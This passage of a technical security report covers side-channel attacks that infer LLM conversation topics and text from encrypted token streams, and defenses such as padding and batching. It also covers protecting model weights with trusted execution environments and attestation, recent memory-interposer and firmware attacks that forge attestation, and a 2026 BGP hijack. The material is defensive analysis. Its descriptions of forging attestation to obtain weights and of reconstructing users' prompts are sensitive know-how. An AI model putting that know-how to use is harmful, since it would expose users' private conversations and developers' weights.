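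The score combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of target conversations that the classifier catches. A perfect classifier scores 100 percent. With the best classifier, scores exceeded 97 percent for 17 of 28 models from the major providers, usually from sizes alone. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models (82 to 84 percent) and Amazon's Nova models (71 to 78 percent), whose traffic revealed less.

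Nearly half the conversations in this experiment were about money laundering, but almost none would be on a real network. False alarms could then far outnumber correct ones, even at a low false-alarm rate. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a ratio of 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. At that ratio, the projected precision for the same 17 models was 100 percent at a recall of 20 percent.

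The projected precision of 100 percent is much less certain than it sounds. The published figures imply that each test used only about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. If one of them causes a false alarm, a classifier that catches half of the targets has a projected precision of 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10,000 ÷ 2,340), or 10.5 percent, and exactly this number appears for several models. A projected 100 percent therefore means no false alarms in about 2,340 questions, which is still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true false-alarm rate of 3 in 2,340. At that rate and a recall of 20 percent, the observer would get about 64 false alarms for every correct one.

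McDonald and Bar Or advise interpreting their results cautiously. But even this pessimistic case would reduce about 50,000 conversations to a list of 65, one of which would be a true match. The list would be weak evidence against any person on it, but very useful to an agency that can investigate all 65 or wait to see who appears again.

The choice of questions also made the task easier. The 100 versions are nearly the same question, which models tend to answer in similar ways, and the background questions were a random mix. The experiment doesn't show how well a classifier would separate questions about money laundering from questions on closer topics, such as tax evasion or a film plot about a crooked bank.

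### NetEcho and the recovery of whole conversations

By 2025 many services grouped or padded their tokens. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorted services into seven common deployment scenarios and attacked six. It left out the most strongly protected one, the vendors' own chatbots for GPT, Claude and Gemini, where an observer sees only padded packets of several thousand bytes.

An observer can partly reverse the grouping of tokens into packets. In one DeepSeek API example, each token added 264 bytes of overhead, so an 804-byte packet had to contain three tokens totaling 804 − 3 × 264 = 12 characters. The observer can't recover each token's length but learns how many tokens the model produced in one step, which also varies with the text.

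As a first test, Zhang and colleagues tried to place each conversation in one of ten medical or ten legal categories. Random guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time.

| Service attacked | Defense in place | Medical category correct | Legal category correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | None | 98% | 93% |
| DeepSeek API | One to three tokens per packet | 94% | 89% |
| GPT-4o API | About two tokens per packet | 73% | 81% |
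| Chatbot built on the GPT API | Grouping, but only between OpenAI and the chatbot's server | 92% | 89% |
| Self-hosted chatbot (simulated) | Padding, but only before the chatbot's server | 92% | 90% |
| Self-hosted API (simulated) | A varying number of tokens per packet | 87% | 86% |

The two chatbots with upstream protection show a problem that providers can't fix alone. Like an API router, a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's API decrypts each answer and re-encrypts it for its own users. Popular chatbot software passes the text on token by token, which removes the provider's protection and lets an observer near the user see the length of each token.

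NetEcho, the full attack, tries to recover both the prompt and the answer. The attacker first sends thousands of similar questions to the same service and stores the resulting traffic patterns. After the attacker records a victim's traffic, a retrieval program finds the stored conversations with the most similar patterns. A language model then writes an answer on the same subject whose token lengths match the recording, and another model generates possible prompts. The attacker submits these prompts to the service, keeps those whose traffic most resembles the victim's, and repeats the process three times.

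Zhang and colleagues report recovering 65 percent of answers and 80 percent of prompts on medical data, and 80 percent of answers and 55 percent of prompts on legal data. These percentages are average similarity scores for characters, words and meaning, not shares of text recovered word for word. The table compares them with the scores for the stored conversations that the retrieval step returned, before NetEcho reconstructed any text. The averages come from the paper's detailed results and differ slightly from the rounded figures in its summary.

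| Text | Similarity of retrieved examples | Similarity after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 57% | 66% |
| Medical prompts | 80% | 83% |
| Legal answers | 63% | 83% |
| Legal prompts | 42% | 53% |

The medical prompts were questionnaires built on one template, so another patient's form already scored 80 percent, and reconstruction added only three points. The results for legal answers are more convincing, particularly on DeepSeek's chatbot, where character-level similarity rose from 42 to 90 percent. On the GPT-4o API, it rose only from 42 to 49 percent.

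Zhang and colleagues' 95 percent success rate calls for the same caution. They count a conversation as recovered when the prompt and answer average at least 50 percent similarity to the originals, and the retrieved examples already pass that threshold on average without any reconstruction. NetEcho clearly extracts private information from defended traffic, but "full conversation recovery" overstates its results in most of these set-ups.

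A curious colleague or a small criminal group could afford this attack. Attacking 1,200 conversations took about $55 in API fees and 150 hours on graphics processors. A larger trial with 100 legal topics cost $1,000 in API fees.

### Agents and model identification

Work published in 2026 extends these attacks to agents, which call a model many times in the course of one task. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten small open models and several thousand runs in which teams of agents worked together. From encrypted traffic alone, their classifier named the model correctly in 96 percent of cases and the type of prompt, out of six, in 67 percent. For agent teams, it identified the task, out of ten kinds, in about 86 percent of cases. (The paper's abstract gives somewhat higher figures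 than its detailed results.)

When the classifier saw only one agent in the team, it still reached 67 to 78 percent accuracy, depending on how the team was organized. Agents may leak more information than ordinary chats because the timing of their planning, model calls and reviews differs from task to task. Even without size information, the classifier identified the task in more than half of cases.

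The set-up favored the attacker. Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models on their own server and captured the agents' traffic inside it, so the traffic never crossed a real network. Some of the differences between models may also come from the formatting that the server added to each message. Those differences might not appear with a provider that uses the same format for all its models.

*AgentPrint*, another study, tried to identify which agent a person was using. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), it reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.866 out of 1. *Detecting Shadow AI* considers such methods for companies that want to find unapproved agents on their networks. It says they require a capture point on the path and separately trained classifiers for each agent and provider. The result is a probability, and it doesn't show which program or person produced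 the traffic.

### How well the results carry over to real networks

All of these attacks work better if the observer knows which model is answering. McDonald and Bar Or trained a separate classifier for each model, and NetEcho needs access to the same application the victim uses. This is probably the easiest condition to meet, because the server's address often identifies the provider and anyone can buy an account. Pouryousef and colleagues also picked the right model out of 20 in 92 percent of cases. The token-length attack even worked on Microsoft's Copilot after training only on GPT-4 answers.

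Both attacks depend on the topics used in training, which is a bigger limitation. Whisper Leak can detect only a subject that the observer chose in advance. In NetEcho's tests, the victims' questions came from the same collections that the attacker had used for probing, and recovery was worse for the 5 percent of conversations least similar to the stored data. This matters little to attackers who know roughly what they are looking for, such as a government with a list of forbidden subjects, but someone trying to read any conversation they intercept would do much worse than the published figures.

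Changes that users make for reasons other than security also make these attacks less accurate. In the 2026 benchmark, wrapping prompts in extra instructions lowered model identification from 93 to 70 percent. A classifier trained on agent teams with one structure fell from 83 to 52 percent when tested on teams with a different structure. An attacker would have to keep collecting new examples as products change, and most of the models in these studies are already old.

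The experiments also gave the observer each conversation already separated from the rest, which Pouryousef and colleagues state as an assumption. This roughly holds for a person who types into a chatbot and waits for the answer, but not for a busy company gateway, which may send many employees' requests to the provider at the same time, sometimes over a shared connection. None of these studies tested such mixed traffic. An observer between the gateway and the provider would have to separate the conversations first and would still see only the gateway's address, so the attacks are likely to be most dangerous close to the user.

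Ordinary network faults offer little protection. When Zhang and colleagues simulated lost and reordered packets at rates of up to 10 percent, topic recognition mostly stayed above 80 percent, though it collapsed in a few cases.

### Padding, batching, delay and injected packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defenses against Whisper Leak, measuring padding on live traffic and simulating the other two. The table gives the classifier's score with and without each defense for GPT-4o mini, which remained unusually easy to attack.

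| Defense | Classifier's score | Cost | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding of each message | 97.5% → 92.9% | Some extra data with each token | Cloudflare (2024), OpenAI and Microsoft (2025) |
| Batching five tokens together | 98.2% → 94.8% | Text appears in bursts | Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, probably for other reasons |
| Injecting fake packets | 98.1% → 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic | No provider named |
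| Random delay | Not measured | Slower answers | No provider named |

A fall of four or five points can matter a great deal when targets are rare. In the main experiment, the models that scored 90 to 93 percent had a projected precision of at most 2.3 percent at a recall of 10 percent. McDonald and Bar Or judge that padding probably removes the practical risk from current techniques. They work for one of the companies that adopted padding, so an outside test would be welcome.

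How well padding works depends on what else the traffic shows. NetEcho's simulations suggest that with padding, an attacker can no longer use lengths and has only the number of tokens per step. A classifier using this number did no better than chance for GPT-4o, but for DeepSeek's models it identified the medical category in 73 percent of cases and the legal one in 54 percent. A provider whose model produces several tokens per step therefore also needs to hide how many are in each step.

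Batching also gave uneven protection. In the simulation, sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most models. Yet in the main experiment, the attack scored 99 percent against Alibaba's Qwen models, which already sent more than four tokens at a time. Against Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55 at a time, it scored 84 percent, with a projected precision below half a percent. Larger groups seem to help, but they make the answer appear in visible jumps.

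Injected packets have to be numerous to defend against NetEcho's topic classifier. Adding up to 20 percent more packets made little difference in most set-ups, while adding 100 percent reduced the classifier's accuracy on the DeepSeek API from over 90 percent to between 12 and 15 percent.

Random delay is the least promising of the four on the available evidence. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work that describes it as weaker than sending equal packets at a constant rate. In the 2026 benchmark, a classifier identified the model just as well without any direct timing information. It scored about seven points lower on prompt types, so delay might still help somewhat when combined with padding.

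Sending the complete answer in one piece removes the sequence of token lengths. The observer still learns the total length, which reveals something about the kind of request but far less than a stream does. Users have to wait for the full answer, which is annoying in a chat but often doesn't matter for software that processes documents overnight. Customers with sensitive material can therefore protect themselves by turning streaming off where the API allows it.

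Adoption is incomplete and hard to verify from published accounts. McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to deploy fixes, and several never replied. Zhang and colleagues wrote in October that only Cloudflare explicitly claimed to pad API traffic, but this was probably out of date, since McDonald and Bar Or cite a change to OpenAI's API software as evidence of padding there. All measurements in Whisper Leak's main experiment predate the fixes.

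### What a weight transfer reveals

The same observer learns much less from a delivery of model weights. The sending server reads a finished file from storage and fills each record to its maximum size, at a speed that depends on the disks and the network. The record sizes and intervals don't depend on the individual numbers in the file, so the observer has no equivalent of a token length from which to infer them.

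An observer can determine the total size of an encrypted transfer to within a fraction of a percent after allowing for encryption overhead and resent packets. A transfer of 1 terabyte could be a model of about 1 trillion parameters at eight bits each or 2 trillion at four bits. An observer who can guess the storage format therefore gets a good estimate of an unreleased model's parameter count, which many developers keep secret. If the developer sends only the changed parts of a model, the transfer size shows roughly how much of the model changed.

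Timing and addresses may be more valuable. A terabyte sent from a developer to twelve data centers in one night suggests an imminent launch and shows where the model will run. A competitor could use this information, and a thief could learn which sites hold a copy and when the next delivery is likely.

Hiding the size and timing of weight deliveries adds fairly little overhead compared with protecting a live stream, because nobody is waiting to read a weight file as it arrives. A developer can add random data until every delivery has the same size, and send deliveries on a fixed schedule whether or not there is a new model. Padding a 1-terabyte file to 1.25 terabytes adds 20 seconds on a link of 100 gigabits per second. The source and destination addresses are harder to hide, although an IPsec tunnel would expose only the gateways' addresses.

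## Experiments on protected hardware at the deployment site

Whoever administers the serving machine can read the weights and prompts, even if the channel that carried them is perfectly secure. Methods for computing on encrypted data could prevent this, but they are not yet mature enough for AI models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025).

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) narrow this gap. They use hardware to isolate code and data from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. But since 2025, researchers have broken several of them, in one case with equipment that cost less than 50 euros.

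### What a TEE protects

Intel's SGX, an older design, isolates a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that usually shares a physical server with others. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. It also blocks other software, including the hypervisor that manages the virtual machines, from accessing that data.

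Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to extend to them. NVIDIA introduced GPU protection with its Hopper generation. Gu, Valdez and colleagues explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) that the GPU relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor to provide it. When the system starts, the two agree on a shared secret and derive keys from it to encrypt the traffic between them. The GPU then keeps the data in a region of its memory that the host can't read.

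The data inside that region is unencrypted. NVIDIA relies on the memory being in the same package as the GPU, where an attacker who tried to probe it would probably destroy the chip.

Outsiders can't easily check how well all this works, because most of NVIDIA's design is closed. Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University had to piece the design together from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages between components. They also reported security findings to NVIDIA.

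A TEE doesn't protect availability. The operator can always switch the machine off.

### What remote attestation proves

Remote attestation gives a developer in another city signed evidence that a server is running a TEE. The hardware hashes the software it has loaded and signs a report containing that hash with an attestation key. The chip's manufacturer certifies this key, which is derived from a secret in the chip. Anyone who receives the report can check that it came from a genuine chip with current firmware and that the hash matches approved software. The GPU produces a similar report.

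The hash is useful only if someone has examined the software it was computed from. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that all parties be able to audit the source code and, ideally, that each be able to compile it and get an identical program. If only the developer builds the program, customers can't rule out hidden code that copies their prompts, and if only the cloud provider builds it, the developer can't rule out hidden code that copies the weights.

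Audited software can still contain bugs that let an attacker in. The report also doesn't show where the machine is or who can open its case, and these details turned out to be very important.

### A weight delivery with attested key release

In the transfer described earlier, the developer encrypted the weights with a file key and sent that key by a separate route. With attestation, a key service can hold the file key and release it only to an approved TEE. Based mainly on Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, a delivery goes like this:

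1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the site, which can keep it in ordinary storage.
2. The site's operator starts a TEE with an approved loader program. The loader contains no secrets, so anyone may inspect it.
3. The loader generates a new key pair. The private key never leaves the TEE.
4. The hardware signs a report that contains the loader's hash and the new public key. It should also include a random number chosen by the key service, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
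5. The key service checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificates, the firmware version and the hash.
6. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the file key with the public key in the report and sends the result. This is called wrapping the key.
7. The loader unwraps the file key, decrypts the weights inside the TEE and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

The operator relays all these messages but sees only the encrypted file, the report and a wrapped key. Substituting a different public key would invalidate the hardware's signature.

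The location of the key service matters because the service can release the weights to anyone. A cloud provider's key service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account there can edit the access rules and decrypt the weights without breaking any hardware. The provider could do the same. A key service on the developer's own machine avoids both risks, but the developer then has to build it securely and check the reports correctly, which is hard.

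The third choice is to run the key service inside a TEE, so the key never exists outside protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, effectively require this. For especially dangerous models, they also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a site has to load the weights.

The list of approved loaders also needs upkeep. If someone finds a flaw in an old version and the key service still accepts that version's hash, an attacker can start it, exploit the flaw and obtain the weights.

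Engineers are turning this design into ordinary cloud software. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes joint work with the open-source project Tinfoil to package encrypted weights as a container image, the standard format for distributing cloud software. Red Hat presented this work as still in development, not as a supported product.

### A user's prompt

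Even if the model runs in a TEE, the cloud provider can still read prompts when its front end terminates TLS.

To prevent this, the TEE sends the customer's software a report containing a public key. The software checks the report against a trusted list of approved hashes, then encrypts the prompt so that only that TEE can decrypt it. The front end, or an API router, forwards data it can't read, and the answer returns the same way. The customer's software has to make the check itself, which an ordinary API program doesn't do.

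### Binding the evidence to the connection

A valid attestation report shows that an approved TEE exists somewhere, but not that the customer's connection ends at that TEE.

An interceptor with a false certificate could exploit the difference in a relay attack. The customer's software connects to the interceptor and asks for evidence. The interceptor requests a report from the real service and passes it on. The report is genuine, so the software accepts it and sends the prompt to the interceptor over its TLS connection.

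The usual defense is to put a hash of the server's TLS key, or a value from the handshake, into the signed report. The customer's software checks that it matches the connection it is using. The interceptor's connection has a different key, so the check should fail.

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding attestation evidence to a TLS connection, and none prevented relay attacks. The researchers also described diversion attacks, which redirect a connection meant for a legitimate server to a compromised machine. Both problems affected real systems, including the one Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp. SC Media attributes the flaw to the protocol's focus on which software a server runs instead of where the server is. An IETF working group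 is using formal verification as it writes a standard.

Encrypting directly to the key in the attestation report protects against a simple relay attack. In the weight delivery above, an interceptor who forwards a genuine report gets back a file key that only the genuine TEE can unwrap. This protection fails if the attacker can forge the report.

### Physical attacks on protected memory

The attacks of 2025 and 2026 use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. All data moving between the processor and that module passes through the interposer. The data is encrypted, but the encryption in current server processors has two weaknesses.

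First, the encryption is deterministic. If the processor writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted versions are identical. An observer who sees the encrypted blocks A, B, A at one address knows that the third value equals the first, without knowing either. By having the processor write known values, the observer can build a dictionary that translates encrypted blocks back into data.

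The second weakness is a lack of freshness. The processor can't detect whether encrypted data from memory is the latest version or an old copy, because both decrypt correctly.

| Attack | Protection tested | Equipment | What the researchers achieved | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Extracted secrets from protected memory and could corrupt or replay its contents | The interposer behaves normally during start-up checks |
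| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Second-hand electronics | Extracted an attestation key within 45 minutes | An unprotected machine can pose as a genuine one |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted Intel's certification key for the machine, and signing keys from a program on AMD | Forged Intel reports and a reused NVIDIA report |
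| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $200 | Took full control of protected virtual machines on TDX, with a smaller effect on AMD | Forged TDX reports |

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that passes the start-up checks and then redirects protected addresses when the attacker flips a switch, according to The Hacker News (2025). WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, only observes memory traffic, which the researchers slowed so they could record it, SC Media reports. They told The Hacker News (2025) that WireTap mainly breaks confidentiality, whereas Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity.

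Both attacks targeted the older DDR4 memory. The WireTap team then attacked DDR5, which newer servers use. Their paper, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), says that earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, while theirs needed only used equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron. The team took the certification key from an Intel machine whose attestation status from Intel was fully up to date. With that key, they could sign a report for any software on any computer.

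TEE.fail also defeated NVIDIA's protection without attacking the GPU. Chuang and colleagues presented an attestation report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own, then ran workloads, including a language model front end, with no protection. This worked because the GPU's report depends on the main processor's TEE to tie it to a particular machine, and they could forge the processor's evidence.

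The interposers in TEE.fail and earlier DDR5 work could only observe memory traffic, and their bulky equipment required slowing the memory bus, which a defender might notice. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (*DDRop*, 2026) built a compact board that runs at the memory's normal speed and takes minutes to install. It silently discards some of the processor's writes, so the processor keeps using old data. On TDX, they used this to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forge its evidence.

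TEE.fail and DDRop require more than brief physical access to the server. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that TEE.fail also requires a compromised operating system kernel, and DDRop likewise requires control of the server's software. A thief who sneaks into a data center would therefore have to compromise the software as well, while the operator already has both kinds of access.

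### Attacks that need no physical access

Two attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP in 2026 used only software. The first, Fabricked, came from ETH Zurich in April and exploits the way AMD processors route memory traffic between their parts. The server's start-up firmware sets up some of this routing. SEV-SNP is meant to protect against hostile firmware, since cloud providers control it. *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (Tom's Hardware) explains that malicious firmware could leave the routing unlocked and stop the processor from setting up a table that controls access to protected memory, while the processor still reported success. The host could then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. The attack worked every time.

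AMD accepted Fabricked as a vulnerability and released firmware updates for three processor generations. A key service should therefore reject reports from machines without the update, although this check still depends on the reported firmware version being correct.

XCA's *Mior* (2026), which followed in September, corrupts the same internal routing by another method and gives a malicious hypervisor much the same powers. These attacks are arguably more worrying than an interposer for an AI developer that rents cloud servers, because an intruder who takes over the host's firmware could carry them out remotely on many machines.

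### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD treat interposers differently from flaws like Fabricked. Intel's official announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

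Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it can't change the memory encryption with an update. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack, but Intel dropped that protection on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Returning to the earlier design isn't realistic because a large model needs that memory.

The researchers respond that physical access is more realistic than it sounds. KU Leuven gives data center maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as examples, and says the attack leaves no trace. Chuang and colleagues point out that many services use TEEs so that users don't have to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks accept any machine with valid evidence, wherever it is.

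Gu and colleagues describe a published threat model for GPUs in which the attacker may have physical access to the host and may read its memory. The model excludes only sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package. This adds to the confusion, because a developer who read it could reasonably expect protection against an attack that uses a 50-euro circuit board.

The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable for outside hackers, who rarely get to touch a cloud provider's servers, but it limits the protection a developer gets. A TEE makes theft harder for the provider's remote administrators and for intruders in its software. It doesn't reliably protect the weights if the provider, or a government that can compel it, sends a technician to attack the hardware. At a site run by the customer, the possible thief has physical control of the servers, so current TEEs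 are a weak defense. RAND recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5, but it specifies TEEs with protection against physical attacks, which these processors do not have.

An attacker can get around physical security at the deployment site by using a server somewhere else. They could buy one, extract its attestation key, and sign a false report that it runs the approved loader. If the developer's key service accepts any genuine chip, it will wrap the file key for the attacker, who can then decrypt a copy of the weights from an intercepted transfer. A route hijacker with a false certificate could also use a forged report to collect prompts from customers who check attestation.

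### Accepting only known machines

The remedy is to check which machine produced the evidence as well as which software it runs. Each processor has a unique identifier, and the manufacturer's certificates tie the attestation key to it. A developer with a dozen deployment sites could record the identifiers of all the processors there and have the key service refuse any others. A key extracted from the attacker's own server would then fail, because its certificate belongs to a chip that is not on the list.

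A list like this is harder to manage for public services, whose customers don't know the provider's machines. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organization running the machines sign a certificate for each processor's identifier. The customer's software checks this certificate along with the usual evidence. In a prototype, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. The Arm version ran only in an emulator because suitable hardware wasn't available.

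AMD and Intel offer something similar, but only for their own processors. AMD can issue cloud providers an attestation key that identifies the provider, and Intel has a system of owner-signed certificates. Sakurai also compares an approach that relies on an additional security chip and took roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds.

None of these methods protects against someone with physical access to a listed machine. Relying on the hardware check therefore requires deciding whose buildings and staff to trust, which many TEE users wanted to avoid. This seems acceptable for weight deliveries, since the developer chooses the sites anyway.

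### The cost in speed

Early users of protected GPUs often saw large slowdowns. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same server with protection on and off. The server had eight B200 GPUs and used Intel TDX.

| Workload | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| One GPU, with adjusted software | Under 1% |
| A 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
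| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Unfavorable set-ups, such as unmodified serving software | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Protection barely slows the GPU's calculations. The delay comes from communication, mainly because each instruction from the main processor to the GPU crosses an encrypted control channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In a synthetic test that sent about 181 instructions for each step of generating text, a step took 2.4 times as long. Recording all the instructions in advance and sending them as one unit cut the slowdown to 4 percent.

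When a model runs on more GPUs, the encrypted traffic between them also adds to the delay. An operator can reduce this delay by using no more GPUs than the model needs.

Loading the weights is also slower, but not by enough to matter. Each GPU receives encrypted data at about 10 gigabytes per second. If a 1-terabyte model is split evenly across eight GPUs and all of them load at full speed, each gets its 125 gigabytes in about 12.5 seconds, compared with the 80 seconds it takes to deliver the model over a 100-gigabit-per-second link.

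Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so an independent replication would be useful, though they say NVIDIA reports similarly low overhead. They didn't measure how long attestation takes or test models spread over several servers, as the largest models may need to be. They also assumed that the hardware was secure. Still, the results suggest that speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid serving models in TEEs.

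### Services that use these designs

Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, which runs AI features on messages inside TEEs, is one of the systems affected by the attacks on attested TLS. Red Hat names Azure AI Confidential Inferencing as an architecture that a major cloud provider already uses to offer protected inference. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, launched in 2024, uses Apple's own server chips. An iPhone encrypts a request only to machines that can prove they run software listed in a public log.

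Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic published a reference design, not an account of how Anthropic serves its Claude models. It names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as cloud providers with confidential computing products that a developer could build on. To give users a private service, a developer that rents one of these products must also keep decryption out of the front end, publish software that others can audit, and give customers a program that checks the evidence before sending a prompt.

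## Recorded route hijacks against encrypted services

In late August 2026, an attacker used a false route to obtain a genuine certificate for a software company's domains, then sent malware to some of its customers over TLS connections that triggered no warning. The Princeton group had shown in 2018 that this kind of attack was possible, and thieves had already used it against two cryptocurrency services in 2022. The 2026 case is probably the best documented of the three, because public routing data recorded it almost minute by minute.

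### The Virtualizor hijack

Virtualizor is a control panel that hosting companies use to create and manage virtual servers. Its maker, Softaculous, rents servers from the German hosting company Hetzner (AS 24940). The servers for software updates, customer accounts and billing had addresses in 162.55.80.0/24. Hetzner announced only the much larger block that contained them, 162.55.0.0/16.

On the evening of 28 August, a route to the /24 appeared with a path ending in "6204 62390 24940". AS 62390 belongs to NexonHost, a Romanian hosting company, and AS 6204 is Zet.net, one of the networks that carry NexonHost's traffic. Hetzner (AS 24940) had not sent this route. Madory (2026), in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, concludes that the route probably started at NexonHost, either because someone broke in or because a customer exploited gaps in the company's security. Nobody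 has publicly identified the attacker.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 August, 20:57 | The false route to the /24 appears |
| 28 August, 21:30 | The attacker's certificate appears in the public logs |
| 29 August, about 08:45 | Hetzner announces the same /24, and the diversion stops within minutes |
| 29 August, about 14:10 | Hetzner's /24 starts to disappear from routing tables |
| 29 August, 19:55 | The false route returns |
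| 30 August, 05:45 | Hetzner announces the /24 again, and the false route disappears |

Virtualizor's own account, *Security Incident* (2026), measures how far the false route spread, using data from 368 networks that share their routing tables with RIPE, the European address registry. At the peak, 272 of them (74 percent) were sending traffic for the /24 towards the attacker, and all 368 had the false route at some point.

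The account describes roughly 22 hours of active hijacking in two waves, but diversion was widespread for only about 13 of those hours. The false route kept appearing and disappearing, and many networks temporarily ignore a route that does this. Only 26 of the 71 ten-minute snapshots from the first wave show more than 100 networks diverted, compared with 53 of 59 from the second. The 13-hour figure is rough, since the company warns that its snapshots can undercount while a route is unstable.

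The attacker obtained a Let's Encrypt certificate covering 26 of the company's domain names 33 minutes after the first false route announcement. Virtualizor's update software connects over TLS, so it would have rejected the attacker's server without an acceptable certificate. With this one, it accepted the server and installed what it received without checking for a signature on the update itself.

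Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware* reports that one hosting company, AlbaHost, found the malicious changes on 5 of its 34 Virtualizor machines. The changes gave the attacker full administrative control over servers that each run many customers' virtual machines. The total number of victims is unknown. Softaculous believes that only a handful of servers installed the update, but it can't produce a list because the requests went to the attacker's server and never appeared in Softaculous's logs. An AI company whose API traffic was hijacked would have the same difficulty identifying which customers to warn.

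### Why the route passed validation

Hetzner had published a route origin authorization (ROA) for 162.55.0.0/16 with a maximum length of 24. The forged path ended in Hetzner's AS number and the block was a /24, so route origin validation (ROV) classified the route as valid. Networks that reject invalid routes therefore had no ROV grounds for rejecting it. There was also no genuine route to the /24 to compete with the forged one. Ipregistry, using data from the routing-analysis project BGPKIT, reports that the forged route reached 584 networks in two public collections within a minute.

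A much simpler check could have stopped the route at its first step. Networks register lists of the customers whose routes they may pass on, and a carrier can reject any route that its customer's list doesn't cover. In *RTBH and RPKI* (2026), a discussion on a RIPE mailing list, a participant points out that neither NexonHost's nor Zet.net's list contained Hetzner, and infers that Zet.net wasn't filtering at all. Zet.net hasn't publicly explained why it accepted the route.

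ASPA would also have exposed the false link between Hetzner and NexonHost, but Hetzner had not published the necessary record. Only 2.9 percent of the ASes in the global routing table had one at the start of September, according to Ipregistry, and even fewer ASes check these records.

### Why the certificate checks agreed

Let's Encrypt's multi-perspective checks (MPIC) use one main location and four remote ones, and they detect a false route only if enough of these locations still reach the real server. In this case, a location could reach Hetzner only if its network had not received or accepted the false /24, so most of the internet followed the false route.

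Let's Encrypt requires the main check and at least three of the four remote checks to succeed. If each location independently had a 72 percent chance of following the false route, about the typical share of RIPE's networks during a wave, the attacker's chance of success was roughly 0.72 × (0.72⁴ + 4 × 0.72³ × 0.28), or about 49 percent per attempt. An attacker who failed could try again. The real odds depend on which networks the five locations use, and could well have been higher because large cloud networks tend to accept the same routes.

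Madory argues that a strict ROA would have limited the spread of the false /24 enough for Let's Encrypt to refuse the certificate. The attacker could still have announced the whole /16 with a forged origin, but Chariton (2026) argues in the same mailing-list discussion that the real route would probably have a shorter path and a higher preference in many networks. Chariton adds that the attacker would have to handle traffic for 65,536 addresses and that far more people would notice the disruption.

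A strict ROA would very probably have prevented this certificate from being issued. In the Princeton group's 2025 tests of same-size hijacks, about 8 percent of attackers could still obtain a Let's Encrypt certificate for a typical victim with ROAs in place. An account-bound CAA record protected by DNSSEC would have been a stronger defense at this step, and Softaculous could have set one up without waiting for Hetzner.

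### Hetzner's countermeasure

Hetzner's own /24 announcement worked because it gave routers a legitimate route that was as specific as the attacker's and usually had a shorter path. At 08:40 on 29 August, 211 of RIPE's 368 networks were still sending traffic to the attacker. That number fell to 13 at 08:50 and to zero by 09:00.

The loose ROA helped Hetzner by making its emergency route valid without waiting for a new record. But Hetzner took almost 12 hours to respond, probably much longer than a new record would have taken, and by then the attacker had held the certificate for more than 11 hours. The incident therefore supports the standard advice to publish strict ROAs, even though they can delay a defense.

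Withdrawing the /24 that afternoon was a serious mistake. The false route had disappeared, but the attacker still had a valid certificate and could announce the route again. The next hijack lasted about ten hours and was more stable than the first. After it ended, Hetzner kept its own /24 in place for several days. By 3 September it had also reduced the ROA's maximum length to 16, so the forged /24 would now be invalid.

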